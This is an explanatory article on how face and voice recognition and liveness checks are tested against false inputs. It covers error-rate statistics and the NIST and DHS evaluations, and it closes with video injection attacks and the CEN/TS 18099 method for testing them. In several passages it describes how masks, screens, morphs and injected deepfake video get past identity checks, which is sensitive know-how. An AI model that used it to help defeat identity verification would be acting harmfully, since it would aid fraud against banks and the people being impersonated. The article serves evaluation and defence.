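# Testing face and voice recognition with false inputs: methods, law and ethics

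## How face and voice recognition work, and how false inputs are scored

Face recognition and voice recognition identify people from measurements of the body. Software compares a new photograph or recording with one already on file and calculates how similar they are. Border gates use this comparison to check travellers against their passports, phones use it to unlock for their owners, and banks use it to match a selfie to the photo on an identity document when someone opens an account online. In biometrics, the field that identifies people by their bodies and habits, "voice recognition" means recognising who is speaking, though elsewhere it can also mean turning speech into text.

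These systems make mistakes even when nobody is trying to deceive them. A passport gate may turn away a passport's rightful owner or confuse one traveller with another. People also cause mistakes deliberately, using a mask, a replayed video, a cloned voice or a passport photo blended from two faces. A *false input* is face or voice data made or altered to mislead a recognition system. Testers measure how well a system resists false inputs by making some and counting how many get through. The meaning of that count depends on how the system reaches its decisions.

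### Embeddings and thresholds

To compare two faces, recognition software first uses a neural network to turn each picture into an *embedding*, a list of numbers of fixed length. In *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian faces, the network takes a cropped and aligned image of 112 by 112 pixels and returns 512 numbers. Voice recognition also uses embeddings. Gautam (2026), in *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents*, tested several voice models on telephone calls; the TitaNet models turn a clip of speech into 192 numbers. Nobody assigns a meaning to each number in advance. When Gautam removed the last 100 of the 192, the error rate stayed the same, apparently because those numbers mostly encoded language and gender, which the callers (largely male Hindi speakers) tended to share.

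Training is what makes the list useful. Developers want images of one person to give similar embeddings and images of different people to give dissimilar ones, as *Data Synthesis with Diverse Styles for Face Recognition via 3DMM-Guided Diffusion* (2025) explains. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity:

s = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings. The top line multiplies their corresponding numbers and adds the products. The bottom line divides by their lengths, so only direction affects the score. The score is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. With embeddings of just two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Some systems measure the distance between embeddings instead. *ScoreShield* (2026) points out that when all embeddings have the same length, both measures rank every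 pair in the same order of similarity.

To turn a score into a decision, the operator sets a *threshold*, the score at which the system switches from rejecting to accepting. The surveillance system in *City Sentinel* (2026) reports a face match above 0.35, but that threshold applies only to that system. In Gautam's trial on live calls, the threshold that balanced the two kinds of error was about 0.33 for one voice model and 0.80 for another, so a score of 0.5 would be a match with the first model and a rejection with the second.

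If same-person pairs always scored higher than different-person pairs, a threshold between the two groups would make no errors. Good frontal photographs come close to this. In the hard part of *UFPR-PEs*, which has covered faces, low resolution and side views, same-person scores drop until the two groups overlap heavily, so any threshold gets some pairs wrong. The *false match rate* is the share of different-person comparisons that the system calls a match, and the *false non-match rate* is the share of same-person comparisons that it fails to match. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate.

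Researchers often summarize this trade-off with the equal error rate, which *ReDimNet2+* (2026) defines as the point where the two error rates are equal or closest. It is useful for ranking models, but few operators would run a system at that point. For a bank, letting a stranger into an account is worse than making a customer try again. Evaluators of face recognition therefore usually fix the false match rate at a low level and report how many genuine matches fail at that level. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software, cites a false match ceiling of 0.01% in requirements from the US standards agency NIST and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards. The best face models have under 1% false non-matches at that setting. NIST's own continuing evaluation is stricter. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes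 an entry in that evaluation ranked 112th of more than 350, with 1.08% false non-matches at a false match rate of one in a million.

All such figures count single comparisons, so if a system allows three tries, the rate per visit can be up to three times as high. More importantly, the tests behind them involve no faked faces or voices. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) defines the impostor in these tests as "zero-effort", meaning someone who claims another person's identity but presents their own face or voice in the ordinary way. The general international rules now in force for measuring biometric accuracy (ISO/IEC, 2021) do not cover deliberate attacks. A false match rate of one in a million therefore reflects chance resemblance between strangers and does not estimate how often a mask would work.

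### Verification and identification

In *verification*, a person claims an identity, and the system compares a new sample with the one reference on file for that identity. It decides whether the claim is true by checking a single score against a single threshold. In *identification*, the system tries to find out who a person is without a claimed name. It compares the sample with everyone in a database and returns the best candidates, as *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes. Police use identification to check people against a watchlist, and a benefits office can use it to check whether an applicant has already signed up under another name.

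Identification is harder than verification because each search makes many comparisons, and any of them can be wrong. At a false match rate of 0.01%, a search through 10,000 people produces one false match on average. Most people who pass a watchlist camera are not on the list, so the system must also be able to return no match. A closed-set test, which includes only people known to be in the database, does not measure this ability, and its results overstate how well a watchlist would perform in practice.

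### Where false inputs enter

A camera or microphone captures a sample, and software finds the face or speech in it and extracts the embedding. A comparator scores the embedding against the reference stored when the person enrolled, and the system applies the threshold to that score to reach a decision. Many systems add a *liveness check*, software that tries to detect false inputs such as masks, photos and recordings. This is known in standards as presentation attack detection, or PAD. A passive check analyses images already taken, while an active check prompts the user to do something, such as blink or turn the head.

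Ramachandra and Busch (2017), in *Presentation Attack Detection Methods for Face Recognition Systems*, mark nine places where someone can attack this chain, following an earlier ISO/IEC diagram. False inputs enter at only some of them. Several of the attacks are ordinary computer break-ins, in which an intruder can overwrite the score or the final decision without using a false face.

In a *presentation attack*, the attacker shows or plays something to the system's real camera or microphone, such as a mask, a printed photo or a recording. Ramachandra and Busch explain that researchers have concentrated on these attacks because the objects are easy to make and the attacker doesn't need to know how the system works inside.

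An *injection attack* happens one step later. The attacker feeds false data into the stream in place of what the camera or microphone captures. Carta (2025), in *Injection attack*, explains why attackers use this method. Good liveness checks now easily spot a screen held up to a camera, and filming a screen also lowers picture quality. A fake video fed straight into the data stream avoids both problems. No screen is filmed, so a check for screen edges or glare will find none.

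A *morph* is one face image blended from two people so that both match it. In the classic attack, the morph enters the system at enrolment, when someone applies for a passport with the blended photo and the passport office files it as the reference. Either person can then present their own uncovered face to the camera at the border. A liveness check there doesn't detect the attack because the face is live and the false input is the stored reference. Carta also lists morphs among the images that attackers can inject, so not every morph enters through a passport application.

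An *adversarial example* is an input with a change computed to make a model give a wrong answer. It is defined by how the change was produced, so it can reach the system in more than one way. It is a presentation attack when the change is printed on a pair of eyeglasses, and an injection attack when an altered image file is inserted into the data stream.

Attackers also differ in their aims. *Impersonation* means being taken for a particular other person, and *evasion* means avoiding being recognised as oneself. The standards use the terms impostors and concealers, but their impostor category also includes people who would settle for passing as anyone on file. An impersonator needs a score above the threshold and an evader needs one below it, so raising the threshold to keep impersonators out makes evasion easier. Evasion mostly matters in identification, where a person on a watchlist gains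 by matching nobody. It can also occur in verification. ISO/IEC's standard on testing liveness checks mentions a person who is forced to unlock a device and wants the attempt to fail.

### APCER and BPCER

That standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, supplies the two error rates that most tests of liveness checks report. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) defines them in nearly these terms:

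- The *attack presentation classification error rate*, or **APCER**, is the proportion of attack presentations of the same species that the liveness check wrongly classifies as genuine, in a specific scenario.
- The *bona fide presentation classification error rate*, or **BPCER**, is the proportion of genuine presentations that the check wrongly classifies as attacks, in a specific scenario.

A *species*, or type, is a group of attack objects made the same way but copying different people, such as paper masks made by one method from several faces. A *genuine attempt* is an honest use of the system by a real person, whether or not they use it skilfully.

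The two rates have to be read together, because a check that rejects everybody has an APCER of zero and a BPCER of 100%. Liveness checks have their own thresholds, which a vendor can adjust to improve one rate while worsening the other. The rates also apply only "in a specific scenario". Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, found that commercial checks rejected far more genuine users in dim light than in office light, with no change to the software.

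The term "false positive" can confuse readers of test reports. In face matching, it usually means a stranger accepted as a match, which is a security failure. In liveness checking, ISO/IEC use it for an honest user flagged as an attacker, which is an annoyance. It is therefore safer to go by APCER and BPCER. It also helps to check how a tester counted cases where the system gave no response, for example because it never registered a face. ISO/IEC define separate rates for these cases, while Howard and colleagues counted every non-response to an honest user as an error.

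APCER covers only the liveness check. To impersonate someone, an attack must pass that check and also match the victim's reference. A photo of the victim, for example, may match perfectly but fail the liveness check. The standard has another measure for the whole system, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, which counts only attacks that end in acceptance. A lifelike mask that resembles nobody in particular can produce a high APCER but a low accept rate.

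The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is calculated separately for each type, or "species", of attack because a pooled rate can hide a weakness to one of them. Suppose a laboratory tries six types of attack on a liveness check, with 200 attempts for each, and 20 attempts succeed, all with one type of mask. The pooled success rate is 20 in 1,200, or 1.7%, but the APCER for the mask is 20 in 200, or 10%. For the other five types it is zero.

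The pooled rate of 1.7% is the success rate of an attacker who picks one of the six methods at random. A real attacker who learns about the mask will use it. The pooled rate also depends on which attacks the laboratory chose to test. If it added six more weak attacks, with 200 attempts each, and none worked, the pooled rate would halve to 0.8% although the check had not improved. The APCER for the mask would still be 10%.

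ISO/IEC compare two imaginary systems that each face ten types of attack. The first detects 90% of all attempts, catching every attack of nine types but none of the tenth. The second detects 85% of attacks of every type. The first is less secure, despite its better average, because anyone who discovers the tenth type can get in every time. If the operator can block that type by other means, such as a guard beside the camera, the first becomes the better choice. Because an average doesn't show which types succeed, the standard requires testers to rate each type separately. Where it allows one summary figure, that figure is the highest APCER (the proportion of attacks wrongly classified as genuine) among the types available to an attacker with a given level of skill and resources.

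### What a perfect score proves

Now suppose that a tester makes 300 attempts with one type of attack and the check stops them all. The measured APCER is zero. The true rate may not be. If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean run is the upper limit at 95% confidence, and Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, gives the general formula for N attempts:

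p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For N = 300 the answer is 0.99%. Mansfield and Wayman use the rule of three, 3/N, which gives 1%. A check that lets through one attack in a hundred would still stop every attack in about one in twenty tests of 300 attempts. The five types with no successes in the six-type example had only 200 attempts each, so each could have a true rate of up to 1.5%. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes at least 3,000 attempts with no successes.

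All of this assumes that attempts are independent, which is rarely true in tests with physical objects. If one in ten masks made from a recipe fools the check every time and the other nine never do, the true success rate across masks is 10%. A tester who makes one mask and presents it 300 times has a 90% chance of recording no successes, and might then report a rate below 1%. Spreading the 300 attempts across 30 different masks, with ten attempts each, would reduce that chance to about 4%. Repeating attempts with one mask mainly tests that mask rather than the recipe. Mansfield and Wayman similarly note that, for honest users, ten samples from each of a hundred people carry less information than one sample from each of a thousand.

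Ordinary false match rates have a similar problem, because the pairs used to measure them are not independent. With 1,000 people, a tester can form 499,500 different-person pairs, but each person appears in 999 of them, so a few people who resemble many others can distort the count. Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, tested what happens when analysts treat such pairs as independent. Limits that should have held 95% of the time failed in up to 55% of trials. Khazem used images of subjects such as products, birds and landmarks, so the size of the error may differ for faces, but the faulty assumption is the same.

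Even a flawless sample covers only the types of attack that the tester thought of. Nobody can draw a random sample from all possible masks, and ISO/IEC warn that error rates measured on one set of attack types do not carry over to another. They may not carry over to another laboratory either, because a more practised tester can get more attacks through with the same materials. An APCER of zero therefore shows only that one team did not get through with one set of objects, whereas an APCER above zero proves that an attack can work, even though another team might get a higher or lower figure.

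### Technology, scenario and operational tests

Much also depends on where the samples come from. Mansfield and Wayman separate three kinds of test, and the current standard keeps their names.

A *technology test* runs software on stored samples. It is cheap, and because the samples never change, anyone who has them can repeat the test exactly and compare many products on equal terms. However, stored samples may not resemble what a system meets in use. Howard and colleagues add that developers can train their products on public collections, which inflates the products' scores when they are tested on those collections, so serious evaluators keep their samples secret. Stored samples are also unsuitable for some liveness checks. Some checks use extra sensors whose signals are missing from old photo collections, and active checks need a live response to an instruction, such as turning the head.

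A *scenario test* brings volunteers into a simulated setting, such as a mock border gate or a room where people take selfies under controlled light. The tester sees the complete system, from the camera to the decision, and knows who each volunteer is and which attempts are attacks. This kind of test costs more and can't be repeated exactly.

An *operational test* measures a system in real use, with its real users. The results can differ sharply from those on prepared samples. Gautam first compared voice models on 400 recorded calls with a second speaker's voice mixed in, then on speech from live traffic. One model's equal error rate rose from 29.8% to 51.3%, no better than chance, and two other models overtook the one that had done best on the recorded calls. Even the good models did badly because the clips were mostly under a second long; with several seconds of speech, error rates of 1–2%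 are normal on a standard benchmark. Gautam attributes the one model's sharp decline to telephone channels and audio compression, though a fault in how it was set up could perhaps look similar. Whatever the cause, the tests on prepared samples had not revealed the problem.

In operational tests, the tester cannot be certain who was really there. The operator of a live system can count the people its liveness check rejected, but cannot easily tell how many were attackers, and has no list of the attackers who got through. An APCER requires attempts that the tester knows to be attacks, so measuring it on a system in use requires someone to attack that system.

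## US government tests of liveness checks with masks, photos and screens

Two US government bodies have tested liveness checks against attacks on a large scale. In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a test in which liveness software sorted stored pictures into genuine faces and attacks. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs a series of tests at a site in Maryland, where volunteers with ordinary phones try the kind of check used for opening an account online. The published results cover only presentation attacks.

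### NIST's test on stored images

Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers. Each developer could submit up to two prototypes in January and February 2023, so the results describe the software of that time. All 82 algorithms were designed to detect impersonation, and 27 also had a separate function for detecting evasion. NIST ran them on about 21,000 genuine images and about 20,000 images of attacks. The images came from a fixed colour camera, and each showed one cooperative person with a neutral expression.

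NIST tested only passive algorithms and excluded depth sensors, infrared light and other special hardware. Such software is still useful because a passport office may receive a photo taken with an ordinary camera in a shop, and some border posts send a plain image to a distant server for checking.

NIST used nine types of attack to test evasion and five of those to test impersonation. The five were in both tests because NIST reasoned that anyone trying to look like someone else is also trying not to look like themselves.

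NIST kept its selection of attacks secret, although every type had already appeared in public documents and developers could have prepared for it. Ngan and colleagues point out that real attackers don't disclose their methods, and wanted to encourage software that copes with unfamiliar attacks and discourage developers from tuning their products to the test.

After the test, the testers named three of the nine attack types: photos on paper or a tablet screen, flexible silicone masks that cover the whole head, and surgical or cloth face masks. They chose these because several developers' algorithms detected them well. The other six types are identified only by number. Withholding their names avoids giving attackers a list of methods that work, but the named attacks are mostly the ones that are easy to detect, so readers who look only at those will overestimate how well the algorithms perform.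 Operators also can't tell whether the hardest type to detect requires an expensive workshop or only items from a costume shop.

### Fixing one error rate to measure the other

Moving a liveness check's threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other, so NIST held one rate at 1% for all algorithms and compared them on the other.

The evaluators set each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly rejects 1% of the genuine images (a BPCER of 1%), or about 212 of the 21,218, and then count the attacks that still get through. Ngan and colleagues call this the convenience-focused measure and recommend it where attacks are rare and long queues are a problem, as at an automatic passport gate. For the security-focused measure, they set the threshold so that only 1% of attacks get through and count the genuine images that the algorithm rejects. This measure suits uses such as access to bank accounts.

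The table gives the best result any algorithm achieved on still images. "Missed" is the APCER when the algorithm rejects 1% of genuine images, and "rejected" is the BPCER when it misses 1% of attacks. A dash means NIST did not use that type to test impersonation.

| Attack type | Impersonation: missed | Impersonation: rejected | Evasion: missed | Evasion: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen | 0.0% | 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
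| Photo or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 0.6% | 6% | 5.2% |
| Silicone mask | 0.0% | 0.03% | 5% | 1.4% |
| Protective face mask | – | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Type 1 (secret) | 7% | 6.9% | 13% | 15.1% |
| Type 2 (secret) | – | – | 12% | 3.5% |
| Type 4 (secret) | 13% | 20.0% | 62% | 19.1% |
| Type 5 (secret) | – | – | 0.0% | 0.05% |
| Type 7 (secret) | 1.2% | 1.2% | 14% | 3.5% |
| Type 9 (secret) | – | – | 5.2% | 2.8% |

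Each row shows the best score any algorithm achieved, and no single algorithm achieved them all. For impersonation, one developer's software was best at stopping silicone masks, another's at stopping type 4 and a third's at stopping type 1.

The security figures are even further from what a customer would get, because each row uses its own threshold, while a working system has one threshold for everything that appears in front of the camera. Rejecting 0.03% of genuine users is enough to stop silicone masks, but to hold type 4 attacks to a 1% success rate, the best single algorithm had to reject 20% of genuine images. An operator who wanted that level of protection against all five impersonation attacks would have turned away at least 20% of genuine users.

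Some of the thresholds are also based on very few images. NIST had 207 images of silicone masks, so the 1% limit amounted to about two images. Even if none of 207 independent attempts succeeded, the true success rate could still be about 1.4%, by the rule of three.

Detecting photos and screens looks like a solved problem in the first row, but less so in the second. The original pictures usually showed the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it. NIST then used versions zoomed in far enough to hide both, and error rates rose for every algorithm, in some cases steeply. Much of the software had probably been detecting the edges and hands as well as the face. The best algorithm still missed only 0.5% of the zoomed attacks when set for impersonation, so good software can find enough evidence in the face region alone. But an attacker can choose how close to hold the picture, and would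 avoid letting their hands show.

Ngan and colleagues also combined four of the more accurate algorithms using sum-rule fusion, which adds up the algorithms' scores for the same image and applies a threshold to the total. This helps when the algorithms make different mistakes. For example, if one mistakes a mask for a face but the other three give it a strongly suspicious score, the total can still lead to the correct decision. The combination beat the best single algorithm on every impersonation type and on most evasion types.

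The gain from combining four companies' programs is encouraging because it required no new detection method. The result probably overstates the benefit a little, because NIST apparently picked the four after seeing how well they did, and a buyer choosing in advance might pick a worse set. Running four products on each selfie would also cost more than running one. Still, the gain across all the impersonation types suggests that developers had found different clues and that no single program used all of them.

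Several algorithms made fewer errors when given a video clip of a person instead of a single frame, but others did not improve. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the impersonation test had only 79 attack clips, 10 of them showing silicone masks.

### Volunteers and phones in the DHS tests

NIST chose its thresholds after the algorithms had scored the images, which an operator can't do with future customers. Its results measure how well an algorithm's scores separate attacks from genuine faces, but not whether the vendor has set a sensible threshold or whether people can take a usable picture with their phones. DHS tests come closer to measuring the last two.

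The first was the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD), which DHS completed in 2024. In remote identity validation, an applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. Software checks that the document is real, that the two faces match and that the selfie shows a live person. RIVTD had a separate track for each of these checks. For the liveness track, DHS accepted six of the eight active systems and 15 of the 17 passive systems that applied. DHS considered the accepted systems broadly representative of the best technology available.

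According to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, volunteers tried the active systems in person, while the passive systems processed pictures taken beforehand. The passive half of the DHS exercise was therefore a technology test too, although its images came from phones and were new to the vendors. In all, 661 volunteers took part, and testers made more than 1,200 attacks.

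DHS asked for systems set to reject about 1% of genuine users, and set the pass mark at 3% for both the share of genuine users rejected (BPCER) and the share of attacks accepted (APCER). When a system gave no answer, that counted as an error if the user was genuine but not if the user was an attacker, because software that hangs fails an honest applicant but doesn't let an attacker in. Under this rule, a system that often fails to answer can still score well on security.

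No active system met the 3% error limit for genuine users. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that their error rates ranged from 3.5% to 58.6% and that the median system accepted 85% of honest attempts. The active systems did better against attacks. Each of the six ran on both iPhones and Android phones, making 12 pairings. Ten pairings met the limit for the simplest attacks, but only six met it for the more elaborate ones. Two active systems stopped every attack.

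Passive systems wrongly rejected fewer genuine users. Nine of the 15 met the 3% limit and the median system made no such errors, though the worst accepted only 62% of genuine pictures. Two passive systems stopped every attack, while another let through 88% of the screens and printouts, which are the cheapest attacks. The median system let through 2% of those.

Of the two passive systems with perfect security scores, one missed the usability limit for genuine users only on the iPhone 14, and the other missed it on all three phones tested, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*. Even if a system stopped all 1,200 attacks, the true success rate for attacks could still be as high as about 0.25%, and higher for any single type of attack.

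DHS analysed 3,024 combinations of liveness check, face matcher and document checker. An applicant has to pass all three steps, so small losses add up. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that the median combination accepted 46% of genuine users, and that fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. As an illustration, three independent steps that each accept 77% of genuine users would together accept about 46%.

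SAIC, the contractor whose laboratory carries out these tests, also sells testing, so it has a reason to stress how badly untested systems do. But Arun Vemury, who directs the biometrics centre at DHS, gave a similar picture in Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*, saying that only 5% of combinations verified at least 90% of legitimate users. The median covers every possible pairing of good and bad components, including many that no competent buyer would choose.

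### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

DHS followed the demonstration with the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which ran through 2025 and again had three parts. One aim was to measure systems against "realistic and sophisticated attacks", according to Intelligence Community News' *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR*. The liveness results, published in March 2026, covered six active and 12 passive systems.

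Paravision (2026), a vendor that took part, reports that DHS ran the tests with 645 volunteers and three phone models (the iPhone 14, Samsung Galaxy S22 and Google Pixel 7) and sorted the attacks into three classes by effort. Class A consisted of printouts and screens, class B included masks and cut-out photos, and class C consisted of attacks that need special hardware or more money.

Each measure had a pass mark, called the threshold, and a more demanding goal. To pass on convenience, a system had to keep its BPCER below 5%. One system passed on APCER with 3.3% and the second-best passive system failed with about 14%, so the pass mark was between the two. Systems also had to meet time limits, and active systems had to satisfy enough users.

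Two of the 18 systems passed on everything. The count by category, from Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, shows where the rest fell short:

- Of the six active systems, two met the BPCER threshold. Three met the APCER threshold, one of them reaching the goal as well.
- Of the 12 passive systems, eight met the BPCER threshold, including three that reached the goal. Only one met the APCER threshold.

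The passive systems mostly accepted genuine users but did not reliably stop attackers. Biometric Update judged that only two of the 11 systems that failed on attacks came close to passing. Liveness checking as a whole performed better than document checking but far worse than face matching.

DHS published the results under code names. The three strongest systems have since become known because their makers identified themselves:

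| System | Kind | APCER | BPCER | Passed every threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-P9 (Paravision) | Passive | 1.7% | about 0.5% | Yes |
| PAD-A5 (Idemia) | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | Yes |
| PAD-A2 (Identy.io) | Active | 0% | 6% | No |

Idemia's system would have missed both of the 3% limits that DHS used in 2024. Unless the two rounds calculated the rates differently, an active system could pass RIVR partly because DHS had loosened its limits.

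Identy.io's result also shows that a system can do well in laboratory certification but worse in a test with new users. In *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), the company says that its technology had earlier scored 0% on both APCER and BPCER in commercial tests to the ISO/IEC standard. In RIVR it again stopped every attack, but it rejected 3.4% of genuine attempts on Android and 6% on iPhones, which was enough to miss the threshold. The company says its check requires no gestures. It competed among the active systems because that half of RIVR tested the whole process of taking the picture, so "active" in these results covers more than checks that make people turn their heads.

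The test results support a narrower claim than the one Paravision drew from its own success, that passive checks can now beat active ones. Its system stopped more attacks than Idemia's but fewer than Identy.io's. Paravision also compared speeds of 2.3 and 23 seconds, but the first is the time software took to process a finished picture, and the second is the time a person needed to complete a whole transaction. The rejection rates aren't directly comparable either, because a volunteer's failure to line up a face with the camera counts against an active system, whereas a passive system starts from a picture that has already been taken.

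A system that stops the highest of the three attack classes may not stop the other two, so a check that catches expensive masks could still miss a printout. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that a passive system from the company Aware stopped every class C attack but missed the APCER threshold. It must therefore have accepted too many of the cheaper attacks.

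### Dim light and unsupervised selfies

The passive half of RIVTD used well-lit pictures that staff had helped to take. Howard and colleagues, most of whom work at SAIC's laboratory, ran a separate study for DHS in September 2024 to find out what difference such lighting and help make. With 634 volunteers, they tested nine commercial passive systems, each from a different vendor, on pictures from the same three phone models that RIVR used. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users.

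The volunteers took selfies in up to three situations. In the first, a staff member guided them under office lighting of 600 to 650 lux (a measure of how much light falls on a surface). The second was the same, but with the light turned down to between 0 and 20 lux, a range from darkness to a dimly lit room. In the third, they were alone in good light and used an app that took the picture automatically once it found a face of the right size in the right place.

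The researchers checked whether each system's BPCER stayed below 3% on the phone where it performed worst. It did for seven of the nine systems in office light, four with automatic capture and only one in low light.

Some of the failures were drastic. One system rejected nobody in office light and 66% of people in low light on the iPhone, but only 4% in low light on the Samsung. Another rejected 44% of Samsung users in ordinary office light, in spite of its 1% setting. With results so uneven, an average over all nine systems says little about any one of them, so Howard and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of the conditions from the effects of vendor and phone:

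log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + system effect + phone effect + condition effect

p is the chance that the system rejects a genuine user, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of that. The baseline of −4.27 means a rejection rate of 1.4% for a typical system in office light. Low light adds 1.40 to the left-hand side, which multiplies the odds by about four and raises the rate to 5.4%. In office light, automatic capture adds 0.70, which doubles the odds and raises the rate to 2.8%.

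The model's 1.4% is lower than the plain average of 4% in office light because a few very bad systems pull the average up. The model also has a limitation that affects its other two figures. It gives each system its own starting point but assumes that low light multiplies the odds of an error by the same factor for all of them. In the data, errors rose sharply for some systems, but on the Samsung, the system that did worst in office light rejected fewer people in the dark. The fourfold increase is best read as a summary of nine very different reactions. Differences between phones were nearly as large as differences between vendors, which is a problem for any service meant for the public, because its users will have thousands of different phone models.

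The result for automatic capture is harder to interpret. No staff guided the volunteer or removed bad shots, as they had for the office-light pictures, and the light was warmer in colour and came more from the front. The apps also cropped faces differently on iPhones and Android phones. Any of these differences could account for some of the doubling.

Howard and colleagues measured only how often systems wrongly rejected genuine users. They made no attacks, so a program that accepted every picture would have ranked first, and the one system that stayed below 3% everywhere may be either excellent or lax. The study does show that tests with good light and helpful staff make passive checks look easier to use than they are. Howard and colleagues suspect that this could also weaken security indirectly, because an operator who gets complaints from customers in dark rooms may loosen the threshold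 for everyone, and the check will then miss more attacks in daylight too.

### From error rates to fraud

If 10,000 people apply for an account and ten of them are attackers using methods like those in RIVR, a check with Idemia's error rates would reject about 480 honest applicants and nine or ten attackers, so 98% of the people it rejected would be honest. If 1,000 of the applicants were attackers, it would reject about 430 honest people and 970 attackers, and 33 attackers would get past it. NIST and DHS measured error rates under attack but not how many attackers there are, and an operator needs both to estimate losses from fraud.

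The results for genuine users in a DHS test apply fairly well to real life, because the volunteers were ordinary people using ordinary phones, with no more practice than a typical customer. The results for attacks apply less well, because the testers' mix of printouts, masks and special hardware may not resemble what criminals use. A fraudster who discovers that a check is weak on one phone model can also buy that model instead of using whatever phone is at hand. For RIVTD, DHS therefore reported the highest APCER across phones and attack types as well as the overall figures.

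An APCER overstates the danger from attacks that would fail at the face match, because it leaves out that step. It also leaves out injection attacks, and so understates the danger from those.

NIST's design is still the better of the two for comparing software, and its 20,000 attack images allow separate figures for nine types of attack. Its weakness is that it used a fixed camera and cooperative subjects, so the results are a poor guide to how well the software handles selfies taken at home at night.

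### Anonymous vendors and the plans for RIVR-2

NIST named the developers but did not disclose most of the attacks, while DHS described its attacks, at least by class, without naming the vendors. Federal News Network reported that DHS would share results within government and with the participating companies, and would publish them without identifying anyone.

Anonymity presumably makes companies more willing to enter a test they might fail, and it fits the department's aim of giving the industry targets. It is much less useful to a bank or a benefits office. Vendors that do well announce which code name was theirs, and the others do not. Of the six active systems in RIVR, PAD-A6 had the worst results in every category, and its customers cannot find out from public sources that they are relying on it.

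DHS plans to start publishing results with names in RIVR-3, the round after next, according to *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026). For RIVR-2, the next round, DHS set out benchmarks in October 2026 for document checking, selfie matching, liveness and the detection of deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic or altered images of a person. It also plans to use harder test data and repeat the tests, so that a vendor's old score doesn't circulate for years after attack methods have changed.

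Deepfakes are the main addition to the RIVR tests. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) describes the expansion as explicitly aimed at deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents. A deepfake played on a tablet in front of a phone is still a presentation attack, and a liveness check can catch it by detecting the tablet. Deepfake detection looks for signs of manipulation in the face itself, so it could still work when the attacker sends the video straight into the data stream and there is no tablet to detect.

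## Tests that feed fake video past the camera

A liveness check can stop every mask, printout and screen in a laboratory test and still accept a fake video that bypasses the camera. Most laboratories test liveness checks to ISO/IEC 30107, which covers only attacks shown to the camera or another sensor. A laboratory can therefore follow the standard fully without trying an injection attack, which bypasses the sensor.

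Injected video has no glare or screen edge for a liveness check to detect, and the face in it may be real. If an attacker injects an old recording of the victim, every frame shows a living person, so software that checks only whether the face looks alive will let the attacker in.

France's cybersecurity agency has required tests with injected video since 2021, when it began certifying remote identity checks. But Carta points out that laboratories without a standard method are free to design their own tests. In November 2024, the European standards body CEN published a common method in the technical specification *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), usually cited as CEN/TS 18099.

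### Delivery methods and fake content

CEN/TS 18099 distinguishes how an attacker gets data into the video stream from what the data shows. The delivery method, or "injection attack method", may be a program that poses as a camera, or one that intercepts real pictures on their way to the app and replaces them. The fake content, or "injection attack instrument", may be a stolen recording, a video altered to show the victim's face, or an entirely artificial face. An attacker with a working delivery method can send any content through it, including the output of deepfake programs that did not exist when the vendor designed its defences.

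The details below come from ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024), a French proposal to turn the European specification into an international standard. The two documents have almost the same list of clauses, though the European one adds a clause on protecting volunteers' personal data. Figures in the European version could differ.

To block fake video, a developer can look for signs that someone has altered or simulated the phone. The developer can also try to detect cameras that exist only in software, make the app's code harder to tamper with, and encrypt the data sent to the server. Encryption would help most if the camera itself authenticated each picture. Experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* consider such authentication technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, and many consumer cameras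 lack it.

Defences that examine the video's content resemble ordinary liveness checks. Software can look for flaws, such as blur around the eyes or mouth, or prompt the user to turn their head or read out a word. It can also send the camera a command to change focus and check that the picture changes accordingly.

An old recording can't respond to a challenge the attacker did not foresee. ISO/IEC therefore recommend that the server choose the challenges at random from perhaps more than a hundred possible sequences. Five actions can be ordered in 120 ways. Few attackers could prepare a polished video for each sequence, so most have to generate the fake live, which usually leaves more visible flaws.

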